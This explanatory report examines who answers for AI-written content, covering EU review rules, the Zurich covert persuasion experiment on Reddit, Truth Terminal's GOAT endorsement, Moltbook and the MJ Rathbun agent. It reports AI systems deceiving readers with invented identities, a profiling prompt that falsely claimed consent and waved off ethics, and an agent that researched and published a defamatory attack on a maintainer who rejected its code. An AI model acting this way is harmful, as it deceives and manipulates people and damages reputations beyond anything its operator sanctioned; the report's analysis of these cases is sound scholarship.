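The first draft would have required more evidence of review. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Cooley, describes a duty to keep logs identifying the human reviewer and the date of approval. Journalists' organisations objected to such detailed rules. The Norwegian journalists' union NJ (2026) argued that editorial media do not need the same regulation as others because they already work under binding ethical principles, and that interfering with editorial operations could conflict with freedom of expression.

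The final code allows media organisations that are already subject to editorial standards to rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the measures and staff for review. They must also publish contact details for whoever is responsible. They do not have to document the review of individual texts.

The guidelines require somebody to have examined the text, so an editorial policy alone does not satisfy the exception. But the Commission says that authorities will focus their supervision of signatories on whether they have followed the code, which mainly requires a policy. Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and an authority can still investigate. However, a signatory with a good policy and a careless employee is unlikely to attract attention until something goes wrong. WITNESS (2026), a human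 rights organisation that took part in the drafting, complained more broadly that leaving the most meaningful safeguards optional makes the rules easier to sign than to enforce.

The logs, if restored, would show who approved a text and when, but not whether that person had read it. The authority would at least have a particular person to question. The logs would also create a risk for newspapers, because a government could use the record of who approved each article to find an editor to pressure.

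Technical evidence cannot establish that a human reviewed the text either. Article 50(2) requires providers to make AI output machine-detectable, and since December 2, 2026 this has included output from older systems. But according to the code, text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, is often too short to watermark with even basic reliability, and most of the shop's replies would be shorter than that. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) studied AI-assisted fact-checking and found that tracking the origin of text through repeated rounds of editing is not feasible. Even a watermark that survived would, like a perfect classifier, show only the text's origin.

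The policy can still be useful evidence, because it must describe the staff assigned to review. If the shop's policy lists one employee with 20 minutes a day and the account publishes 200 texts a day, an authority can work out that she did not check the facts in each one. The approval software may also record how long each draft stayed on her screen. A company that hasn't signed the code has to show by other means that it complied and can expect more requests for information. The Uber case suggests that any company, signatory or not, would be wise to keep some record of its reviews in case it has to prove them.

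For now, a dishonest operator can avoid both labelling the text and reviewing it properly by falsely claiming that somebody reviewed it. This takes as little effort as labelling, and outsiders will seldom have reason to question the claim unless the text contains a noticeable error. An operator that reviews nothing may therefore escape notice for a long time if its system is usually right, while one that checks conscientiously but misses a single dangerous mistake attracts a complaint. Companies or regulators could test for real review by planting known errors among the drafts and counting how many the reviewer catches, but the code does not require this.

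## The Reddit persuasion experiment and platform rules on automated accounts

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on Reddit to test whether the comments could change people's minds. The people they argued with did not know they were in an experiment or that an AI had written the comments. The researchers said a member of their team had reviewed each comment before it was posted. Outsiders could not verify this, and even critics who accepted it objected to some of the comments the reviewers had approved.

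The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million members where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Posters who change their minds, even partly, award a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them. The forum bans bots and undisclosed AI-generated content, as Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

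### How the accounts worked

AI systems did most of the work. The researchers' abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes these steps:

1. An AI model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earlier won deltas.
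3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament.
4. A "semi-automated" account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

The researchers told the moderators that they had not written any comments themselves. In the garden shop's terms, they approved each item.

The researchers tried to launch 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, so the accounts still seemed to work but other members could not see their posts. The researchers stressed that no forum member had suggested that AI was writing the accounts' comments. Reddit's spam filters did better than the members, although they may have reacted to how the new accounts behaved rather than to the text.

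The researchers reported 1,783 comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, but the archive that moderators later released with Reddit's permission contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

### The invented identities

One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and another an employee of a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the archive and found that 42.9% of the comments claimed a social, professional or personal identity in the first person, and almost two-thirds appealed to first-hand experience. Earlier studies of the same forum had found that most human replies make no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and found no systematic errors in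 the 100 identity labels they checked. The identity category is broad, so many of the claimed identities were less dramatic than those in the news reports.

The researchers had allowed for such inventions. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a planned prompt that prohibited lying about "facts and real events" but let the model make up a persona and describe its past experiences. This distinction is hard to maintain on a debating forum, because when somebody argues from what she has seen working at a shelter, her job is one of the facts that readers use to judge the argument.

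Another prompt, used to profile the posters, falsely stated that they had given informed consent and donated their data, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It also instructed the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. The companies that developed the models are harder to blame because the researchers gave the model a false reason to cooperate.

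### What the researchers found

Posters awarded deltas to 18% of the personalised comments, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of the community-aligned ones, compared with about 3% of human replies. The researchers concluded that their AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

The profiling seems to have achieved little. The 95% confidence intervals were 13% to 25% for personalised comments and 12% to 23% for generic ones, so the study could not show that knowing a poster's ethnicity or politics helped.

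The comparison with humans also has weaknesses. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only the 478 that were not later deleted. They reported 137 deltas for all 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7%, which is still well above the human baseline. Willison points out that the result may show only that debaters who can invent personal stories, human or machine, do better than those who stick to the truth.

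The forum is also an unusually favourable place to persuade people, because its members post their opinions and ask for counterarguments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants who had a single openly persuasive conversation. In the covert group, 40% never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The Zurich results are therefore a poor guide to how well covert AI persuasion works on people who haven't raised a topic and asked for arguments about it.

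### How the review counted for and against the researchers

In their defence, the researchers told the moderators that they had "manually reviewed each comment posted to ensure they were not harmful", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media reports that they also argued they had not technically broken the forum's rule against bots, because a human had reviewed and posted each comment. They admitted breaking the rule against undisclosed AI text and apologised for it.

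The argument about bots is plausible, and it resembles the reading of California's bot definition under which a person's click is enough to keep an account from counting as a bot. But it doesn't answer the moderators' main complaint, that members came to the forum to talk to people. A member who confided in a supposed fellow abuse survivor was equally deceived whether software or a researcher posted the comments.

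The review also made the researchers easier to blame. Willison asks how a team that checked for unethical content could have approved a comment describing the writer's Hispanic wife and her relatives' immigration histories, all of which were invented. The shop's employee could say she did not know the claim about the weedkiller was false, but a researcher who approved a comment by a "rape survivor" knew that no such person had written it. He could have rejected it and could foresee that readers would believe it, so he clearly met two of Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame.

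The team had time to read every comment. It posted about 15 a day, with a median length of 226 words, and a person can read a day's comments in about 15 minutes. The reviewers may have read every word and still failed, because they were checking for harm and not for honesty. They were also part of the team that wanted the comments to persuade, and the abstract does not include the number of comments they rejected.

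### How the moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended. On April 26 the moderators informed the forum, calling the experiment "psychological manipulation", and filed a complaint with the university. They said they would have refused permission if asked. They did not object to research in general. They had helped more than a dozen teams, and they accepted a study in which OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

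Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the research team. A spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had also refined its detection tools (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that the study offered important insights, that its risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. After the story spread, the university announced an investigation and said the researchers had decided not to publish.

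The university and the researchers described the ethics committee's role differently. The researchers wrote that the committee had approved the study. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee reviewed it in April 2024, called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers relied on this review even though they had not followed its advice. The university said that the committee's recommendations are not binding, so it could not enforce them, and that the researchers themselves are responsible for their projects.

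The committee may not have reviewed the final design. Search Engine Journal reports that, according to the moderators, the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. If so, the committee approved a different design from the one the researchers used, much as an editor might approve a text that software then rewrites.

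It was unclear who the account operator was. A data protection official told Swissinfo that she did not know whether the university had conducted the research or individual researchers had done so on their own initiative. She had to find that out before deciding whom to investigate over the profiling of Reddit users.

The committee promised a stricter review process and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

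### Whether the secrecy was necessary

The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, and that malicious users of AI would not ask for consent either. They said society therefore needed to learn how persuasive AI is when people don't know it is being used.

Ethics committees sometimes waive consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists the usual conditions. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, the study must be the only way to answer the question, and the knowledge gained must justify the waiver. Participants must also learn about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. Hurst thinks the trauma therapist persona probably made the risk too high, though she concedes she might not have predicted this if she had been on the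 committee. She would have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school's administration before doing research there.

Part of the secrecy was avoidable. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), all participants gave informed consent but did not learn whether they were talking to a human or an AI. This design would have avoided deceiving people who had come to the forum for their own reasons. It would not have fully met the Zurich team's objection, since participants would still have known that researchers were observing them.

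### What four platforms require

The researchers' defence distinguished between automating an account and using AI to write its text. Platforms make the same distinction but disagree on which of the two should be labelled.

| Platform | What triggers a label | Who declares it | Does human approval matter? | Who is sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Automation of the account | The developer, by registering it | Probably, because Reddit checks whether a person is behind the account | The account |
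| X | Automation of the account; in a test, AI origin of the post | The account holder; in the test, X's own software | Not clearly | The account |
| Meta | AI origin of realistic video or audio | Whoever posts it | No | The post, then the whole profile or Page |
| GitHub | Nothing, but automated accounts have their own rules | The person who sets up the account | No, the owner answers either way | The account and its owner |

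Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced its current system for automated accounts on March 25, 2026, under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Since March 31, permitted automated accounts have carried an [App] label on their profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit may restrict or ban unlabelled bots. It may also ask an account that does not seem human to confirm that a person is behind it, according to Social Media Today.

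The Zurich accounts could probably have passed that check because a researcher was behind each of them. Their comments would still have broken the forum's own rule on AI text and, as a moderator argued, Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation. The [App] label tells members when software runs an account, but an account without the label may still publish AI text that a person has approved.

Meta requires people to label realistic AI-generated video and audio on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its help page exempted still images before the latest change. The page's examples do not include text, so the shop's replies would need no label on Facebook, and the Zurich comments would not have needed one either. A realistic AI-generated video needs a label even after human review, as deepfakes do under the EU's rules.

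In December 2026, Facebook tightened enforcement and stopped recommending realistic AI content that it detects and the creator has not labelled, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*. Creators can regain eligibility by adding the label, or ask for a review if Facebook has made a mistake. Those who repeatedly fail to label their posts face restrictions on their entire profile or Page. Facebook also replaced its "AI Creator" label with "AI-generated Page" and limits the reach of Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person without this label.

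A rule based on origin is hard to apply to content that is only partly AI-made. In 2024, Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on real photographs that people had retouched with AI tools. After photographers complained, Meta renamed the label "AI info", as Rijo (2026) recounts in *AI disclosure label*. The label "AI-generated Page" could draw similar complaints from people who write their own scripts and use AI only for the pictures.

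Meta can disable accounts as well as apply labels. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a post that it found could mislead the public on an important matter. After the Board asked Meta about accounts linked to the page that published the post, Meta disabled three of them for inauthenticity and engagement abuse, which also removed the page. Meta had allowed the page to earn money through its Stars programme.

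X has long made account holders responsible for what automated tools do with their accounts. It also offers a label for automated accounts that names the person or organisation running them. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a test of labels on individual posts, which X showed advertisers in November 2026. X's software applies these labels automatically, and they indicate whether and how AI was used. Creators can dispute a label, and X hopes to use their objections to improve its detection. Such labels might one day distinguish a photograph edited with AI from an image generated entirely by AI, but they would not show whether a person had checked a reply before it was posted.

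GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, has the clearest rule on responsibility. Its terms of service allow "machine accounts" for automated tasks, but a human must set up each one, accept the terms and take responsibility for what it does. Several people may direct the account, but its owner remains ultimately responsible. Whoever set up MJ Rathbun, the AI agent that attacked a software maintainer, would therefore be responsible to GitHub even for posts he had not approved. However, the rule binds the owner only to GitHub and does not give the maintainer a right to compensation.

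None of the four platforms defines an adequate review, although the European Commission has done so for published text. They can more easily detect automated behaviour or an AI-made video, or hold an owner responsible whatever happened, than judge whether a review was adequate.

### Why US law mostly shields the platforms

American platforms write such rules largely by choice. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If the shop's false reply about the weedkiller appears on Facebook, the customer can sue the shop but usually not Meta. The law also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, so a platform can ban one account without becoming liable for the accounts it doesn't ban. The law has exceptions,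 including federal criminal law and intellectual property.

Section 230's protection is less certain when the platform's own AI system writes the text. The law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. If a platform's chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, it is hard to identify anyone but the platform as the source of the accusation. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection, but the court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

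The platforms' best counterargument is that an AI system often condenses what other people have written, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. Courts have tended to ask whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Under that test, a summary that accurately repeats a defamatory review has a stronger claim to protection than one that adds a new accusation. A person who asks a chatbot to write a lie has also helped to create it, which makes responsibility harder to assign.

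Section 230 protects users as well as platforms, so an account operator might try to rely on it. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a man did not legally become the author of an email by choosing it for his online newsletter and lightly editing it. The shop could argue that it too only selected text, which another company's AI system supplied. But a court could readily find that the shop was at least partly responsible for creating the replies, because it set up the system, gave it instructions and asked for them, whereas the man in *Batzel* had received a message that somebody else had decided to write.

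### When an agent acts inside a customer's account

Platforms also have to decide whether a person can authorise an AI agent to use an existing account. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over this in a federal court in California. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon while logged in as the customer. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary browser and broken computer fraud laws by accessing customer accounts without Amazon's permission. Perplexity replied that the agent was acting for customers, with their permission.

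In March 2026 the judge found that Amazon was likely to win because a customer's permission did not count as Amazon's. She issued a preliminary order requiring Perplexity to keep the agent out of password-protected accounts. An appeals court paused the order that same month, so the agent could keep shopping during Perplexity's appeal.

The dispute is about access, which is a separate question from who is responsible for a bad purchase. A customer might have to pay for what an agent ordered through her Amazon account even if she had no right to send it there. If she did have that right, she might still be able to claim against Perplexity for an agent that bought 40 bottles of weedkiller instead of four.

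## Truth Terminal and other AI characters run by people

Truth Terminal is an account on X where Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher from New Zealand, publishes text he selects from an AI system's output. Unlike the Zurich researchers, who hid their use of AI from readers, Ayrey made the AI the account's main attraction. The account began posting in June 2024 and had nearly 250,000 followers by October 2025. In October 2024 Ayrey approved a post endorsing a cryptocurrency that was worth more than $1 billion on paper about a month later. The AI wrote the post, so the case raises the question of whether a person is responsible for AI-written text they choose to publish.

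### How Ayrey chose the posts

Ayrey trained Meta's Llama language model further on his conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus model. In *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, Walker (2025) writes that Ayrey had used Claude as a diary and tried to talk it into saying things it shouldn't. Ayrey then connected the retrained model to software that let it read its X feed and draft posts.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to many different posts, which Ayrey calls branches. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he says he selects branches and works towards "branches of novelty". He told Walker that the model cannot post without him. If a draft might do serious harm, such as inciting a riot, he asks for more drafts and tries to pick the one that best represents the AI's intent. He said that he "can't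 cheat" and has "to let it tweet".

Some descriptions of Truth Terminal leave out the role its creator, Andy Ayrey, played in running the account. In *Truth Terminal*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) called it an autonomous chatbot that generates content independently, and IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* says it runs its account without human involvement. But a note that X users proposed on October 20, 2024, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), said that the bot wrote the content and its creator curated and posted it. It is therefore fair to call the drafting autonomous, but not the decision to publish.

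Ayrey seems to have become stricter over time, though most of the evidence comes from Ayrey himself. In a 2025 Pirate Wires profile by Blake Dodge, he mentioned "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet", and Dodge reports that he eventually built a filter to reduce the model's dealings with cryptocurrency traders. By October 2025 he was calling full autonomy "irresponsible". Dodge also reports that the account once posted about a coin because somebody had threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave, so either Ayrey approved that post or he was not yet checking everything.

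### The grant and the coin

In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin after a public exchange with the account. The Daily Dot quotes a post from the account requesting a stipend for "my creator". Ayrey told Walker that Andreessen had first checked with him privately that the AI was truly autonomous. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey, who controlled the software and could shut it down. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* reports that the money went into a separate wallet and that withdrawals needed approval from Ayrey and a council.

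On the evening of October 10, 2024, the account posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus, a reference to an obscene image from an old internet prank. About an hour later, somebody replied with a link to GOAT, a new memecoin named after the species. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency built around a joke, usually with no business behind it. According to *Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events*, Ayrey asked the model at 1:16 a.m. whether it endorsed the coin, and the endorsement appeared at 1:28. He told Walker that he had asked several times, looked at all the possible answers, and approved the post because basically all of them were endorsements.

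GOAT reached its highest price, $1.36, on November 17, 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus*. About a billion coins existed, so together they were worth roughly $1.36 billion at that price, although, as the blog amistrongeryet points out about such totals, nobody could have sold all the coins at that price. By August 12, 2026, the price had fallen about 99%, to $0.0138, according to Delta's *Goatseus Maximus*.

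Ayrey and the account both received coins as gifts. Hoang (2024) reported in *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’* on October 21 that Ayrey owned 1.25 million GOAT and planned to distribute some of it. At the $300 million valuation that Horowitz and Andreessen mentioned the next day, his coins were worth about $375,000. The account's wallet held far more. Walker puts its peak value at about $50 million in one passage and $66 million in another.

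In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation for the account. The foundation privately sold some of the wallet's Fartcoin, another memecoin, and spent part of the proceeds on more GOAT, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. Walker describes a planned non-profit, the Truth Collective, that will own the wallets and intellectual property until the law allows AI systems to own things. Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal* reports that the project's wiki still lists the non-profit as in progress. People therefore decide what happens to the money, regardless of what the character posts about owning itself.

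### Who promoted GOAT

The argument that the model promoted the coin depends on Ayrey's check. If nearly every branch endorsed the coin, he didn't pick a rare answer that suited him. But the branches all started from a single question he had asked and a feed that traders were filling with talk of coins. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that buyers of GOAT coaxed the model into discussing it. Ayrey complained that "100%" of its branches were "coin shilling" and said he would have to rethink how the software handled mentions. So the branches may have matched only because the traders had influenced all of them.

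The case against Ayrey is simpler because he asked the question, read the answers and approved the post, and he could have chosen not to publish it. Protos argues that he had legal obligations on truthful advertising, disclosure and promoting securities.

The US rules on paid promotion support part of this argument. The Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, call for a clear disclosure when an endorser has a connection to the seller that the audience would not expect and that could affect its trust in the endorsement. Payment is such a connection, and gifts can be too. An endorser need only appear to be an individual, so an AI character might qualify, but only the people behind it could make the disclosure or pay a penalty.

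Ayrey says that neither he nor the model created GOAT, and no payment from its anonymous creator has come to light, so the original endorsement may have needed no disclosure. Holders then sent coins to Ayrey and to the account. Walker explains that memecoin investors make such gifts in the hope of promotion, and reports that Ayrey and the account later praised GOAT. Those later posts are harder to defend, especially if readers saw the praise on one account but would have had to look on another for Ayrey's disclosure.

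The securities rules are a weaker basis for a complaint. US law requires anyone paid by an issuer, underwriter or dealer to promote a security to disclose the payment. In 2022 Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle charges that she had promoted a crypto token without disclosing her $250,000 fee. But on February 27, 2025, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission stated that typical memecoins are not securities. They reasoned that the coins' value comes from speculation and market sentiment, as with collectibles, and not from a promoter's work in running a business. The statement does not bind courts, and the staff noted that other laws against fraud may still apply. If the staff are right, buyers of GOAT cannot rely on the disclosure rule.

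The model wrote the endorsement and Ayrey published it, so it is best described as the work of both. The traders also had a part in it. But any duty to disclose a financial interest fell on Ayrey, because he was the one who knew about his coins and could act on that knowledge.

### Choosing a post as an act of expression

A curator can make an account express almost any opinion without writing a word. This weakens the objection Ayrey could make that he was only passing on what the model produced. Suppose 5% of a model's drafts praise a certain coin. A curator who asks for 20 drafts has a 64% chance of getting at least one that praises it, and with 90 drafts the chance is 99%. He can publish that draft and truthfully say that an AI wrote all of it, but his followers won't see that 95% of the model's drafts don't praise the coin.

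Ayrey says he did the opposite with GOAT and looked for the typical answer. This made the post a fairer sample of the model's output, but he still decided to send the typical answer to the account's followers. He says he would have kept looking if the draft had been dangerous.

US constitutional law treats selection as expression. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the organisers of a parade were speaking when they chose which groups could march, even though they had not written the groups' messages. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the case in which Justice Barrett wrote about AI and human choices, the majority reasoned similarly about platforms that select and arrange their users' posts.

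These cases protect curators from the government but don't settle who must compensate whom. On liability, *Batzel v. Smith*, the newsletter case, favours people who only select text. Ayrey's position is weaker because he trained the model and asked it the question. A curator also can't easily claim the freedom to choose as his own while denying that his choice reflects on him.

### Human words presented as AI speech

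Hoang reports that GOAT lost half its value in a day in October 2024, after a typo in one of the account's posts made people suspect that a human was writing them. The note about Ayrey's curation, which had appeared only the day before, may have added to the doubts. The coin partly recovered after Ayrey blamed the model's limitations. Memecoin prices often swing wildly, but the episode suggests that people bought GOAT partly because they believed a machine had written the posts.

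That belief gives people a reason to pass off their own writing as a machine's. The comedy podcast *Dudesy* was billed as written and directed by an AI, and one of its hosts insisted in 2023 that the AI was "not fake". In January 2024 the estate of the comedian George Carlin sued over an hour-long *Dudesy* special that imitated him. A spokesperson for the show then said that Dudesy was a fictional character and that the other host had written the whole special.

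Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, raised the same doubt about thousands of accounts. Its agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion and plot against humanity, and people shared screenshots as evidence that the agents were acting on their own. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found signs that people had written or directed some of the viral posts, according to The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that security researchers found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents. A flaw also let people post as any agent.

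Even without such tricks, people shaped what the agents posted. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, style and topics. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes a description of the result as "more puppetry than autonomy". For some accounts, this overstates the owner's control. An owner who gives an agent a standing instruction to be curious about philosophy hasn't written or even seen the post about consciousness that it publishes a week later.

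Li tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones. The software behind most agents activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment. For each account, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. An agent with gaps of one, one, one and 13 hours also averages four hours, but scores 1.3. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1.0 as human-influenced.

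*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) and Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* gave other estimates, as did GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text.

| Source | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 9,838 accounts with at least five posts | Regularity of posting times | 54.8% human-influenced, 15.3% autonomous, 29.9% unclear |
| *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* | 4,217 accounts, excluding spam | Posting patterns and statements in profiles | 15% to 20% with some human steering |
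| GPTZero | 134 posts | AI-text detector | Mostly AI-written |
| Propensity Labs | The 1,000 most popular posts | Mainly a language model's judgement of the writing | Mostly human-written |

The results conflict partly because the methods measure different things. A text detector can at best show whether a person or an AI wrote the words, so it would miss a person who told an agent what to write. GPTZero also found that the few human-written posts attracted more engagement, which may help explain why Propensity Labs found so many among the most popular posts.

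Li's study is the most detailed, but its figures are shaky. He had no accounts whose human involvement he knew for certain, and 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify. His main check was a shutdown that he says lasted 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, and Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But elsewhere he explains a rise in regular accounts after the restart by saying that scheduled agents resumed before people did. The shutdown could also distort his timing scores. An agent that posted ten times, exactly four hours apart except for one 44-hour gap, would score about 1.5 and count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the gap.

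Li's best-known finding is that no clearly autonomous account started any of six viral topics. He could classify the timing of only four of the accounts that started them. Even if every classifiable account had been equally likely to start a topic, there was about a 51% chance that none of the four would be autonomous.

Irregular timing doesn't prove that a person was typing. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes a prominent account, eudaemon_0, that posted 6,224 comments in 11 days, 19% of them less than a second after the one before, which is faster than a person can type. Yet Moltbook briefly suspended the account for failing a test meant to show that it was an AI. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which collected data on 175,036 agents over 61 days, states that it cannot distinguish autonomous accounts from those that people directed or operated.

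### What an "AI" label can hide

California's bot law and the EU's labelling duties deal with machines that people might mistake for humans. Neither requires a label for human writing presented as a machine's, though consumer protection or fraud law might apply if somebody used the pretence to sell something. An "AI" label could be false on a Moltbook post that a person had typed. The same label would be accurate on Truth Terminal's posts, but readers could still take it to mean that nobody had chosen which posts to publish.

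Knowing who runs the account helps more. A prospective buyer of GOAT would have learned from X's label for automated accounts, which names the operator, that Ayrey ran the account. She still would not have known that he approved the endorsement, or that he owned 1.25 million of the coins ten days later.

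## The AI agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had neither ordered the article nor read it before it was published. The operator may not have approved any of the agent's posts, unlike Andy Ayrey, who approved each of Truth Terminal's. In that case, any legal responsibility the operator has would depend on how they set up and supervised the agent.

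### The rejected code and the article

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes to accept. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that a surge of poor AI-written submissions had led the project to require a human who understands each change. The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. Its GitHub account submitted a small speed improvement for a task that Willison (2026) notes was labelled "Good first issue". The project keeps such tasks for beginners to learn on, and Shambaugh had spent longer describing this one than fixing it himself would have taken. He closed the submission.

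The agent then searched for information about him and posted an article of about 1,100 words on its website on February 11. In it, the agent attributed his decision to insecurity and prejudice, and accused him of protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent linked to the article in the public discussion of the rejected code. It later posted an apology, but the article stayed online. The maintainers eventually decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

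Some readers believed the article. Shambaugh informally estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where somebody had linked directly to its website.

### What the operator had set up

The operator came forward about six days after the article appeared. Their statement, which the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces along with Shambaugh's fourth post, calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. It describes this set-up:

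- The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data.
- It scheduled its own recurring tasks, such as finding projects, submitting changes and answering comments.
- It blogged often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages.
- The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

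The operator's messages were usually five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator typically answered, "you respond, dont ask me". These reports gave the operator a chance to approve the agent's replies, and the operator declined it.

The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh. One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the surrounding lines suggest that the word "not" is missing. After the agent reported that people disliked the article, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. The operator has not explained why.

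OpenClaw agents take their personality from a file called SOUL.md, which they can rewrite. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. It also included instructions not to behave obnoxiously or leak private information, and listed everything else as "fair game". The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and standing down were added. The agent may have added them itself, perhaps after spending time on Moltbook.

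### How much the agent did by itself

A reader of Schneier's post about the case, *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The operator has since published the personality file, but nobody can confirm that it is genuine or complete. Shambaugh considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
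|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could, and later apologised | Only the operator has the private messages |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could message the agent at any time and took six days to come forward | The agent attacked nobody else, which does not fit a troll |
| A person pretended to be an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen an attack like this before, and people have posed as agents on Moltbook | The account was active day and night for 59 hours |

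Shambaugh and a reader, Robert Lehmann, worked out the 59 hours from GitHub's records. The agent published the article eight hours in. The records make it very unlikely that a person was typing everything, but they hardly help distinguish between the first two explanations. An operator who wanted an attack needed to send only one sentence, and the agent could have done the rest at the same speed and in the same style. The 75% therefore depends a good deal on whether the operator is telling the truth.

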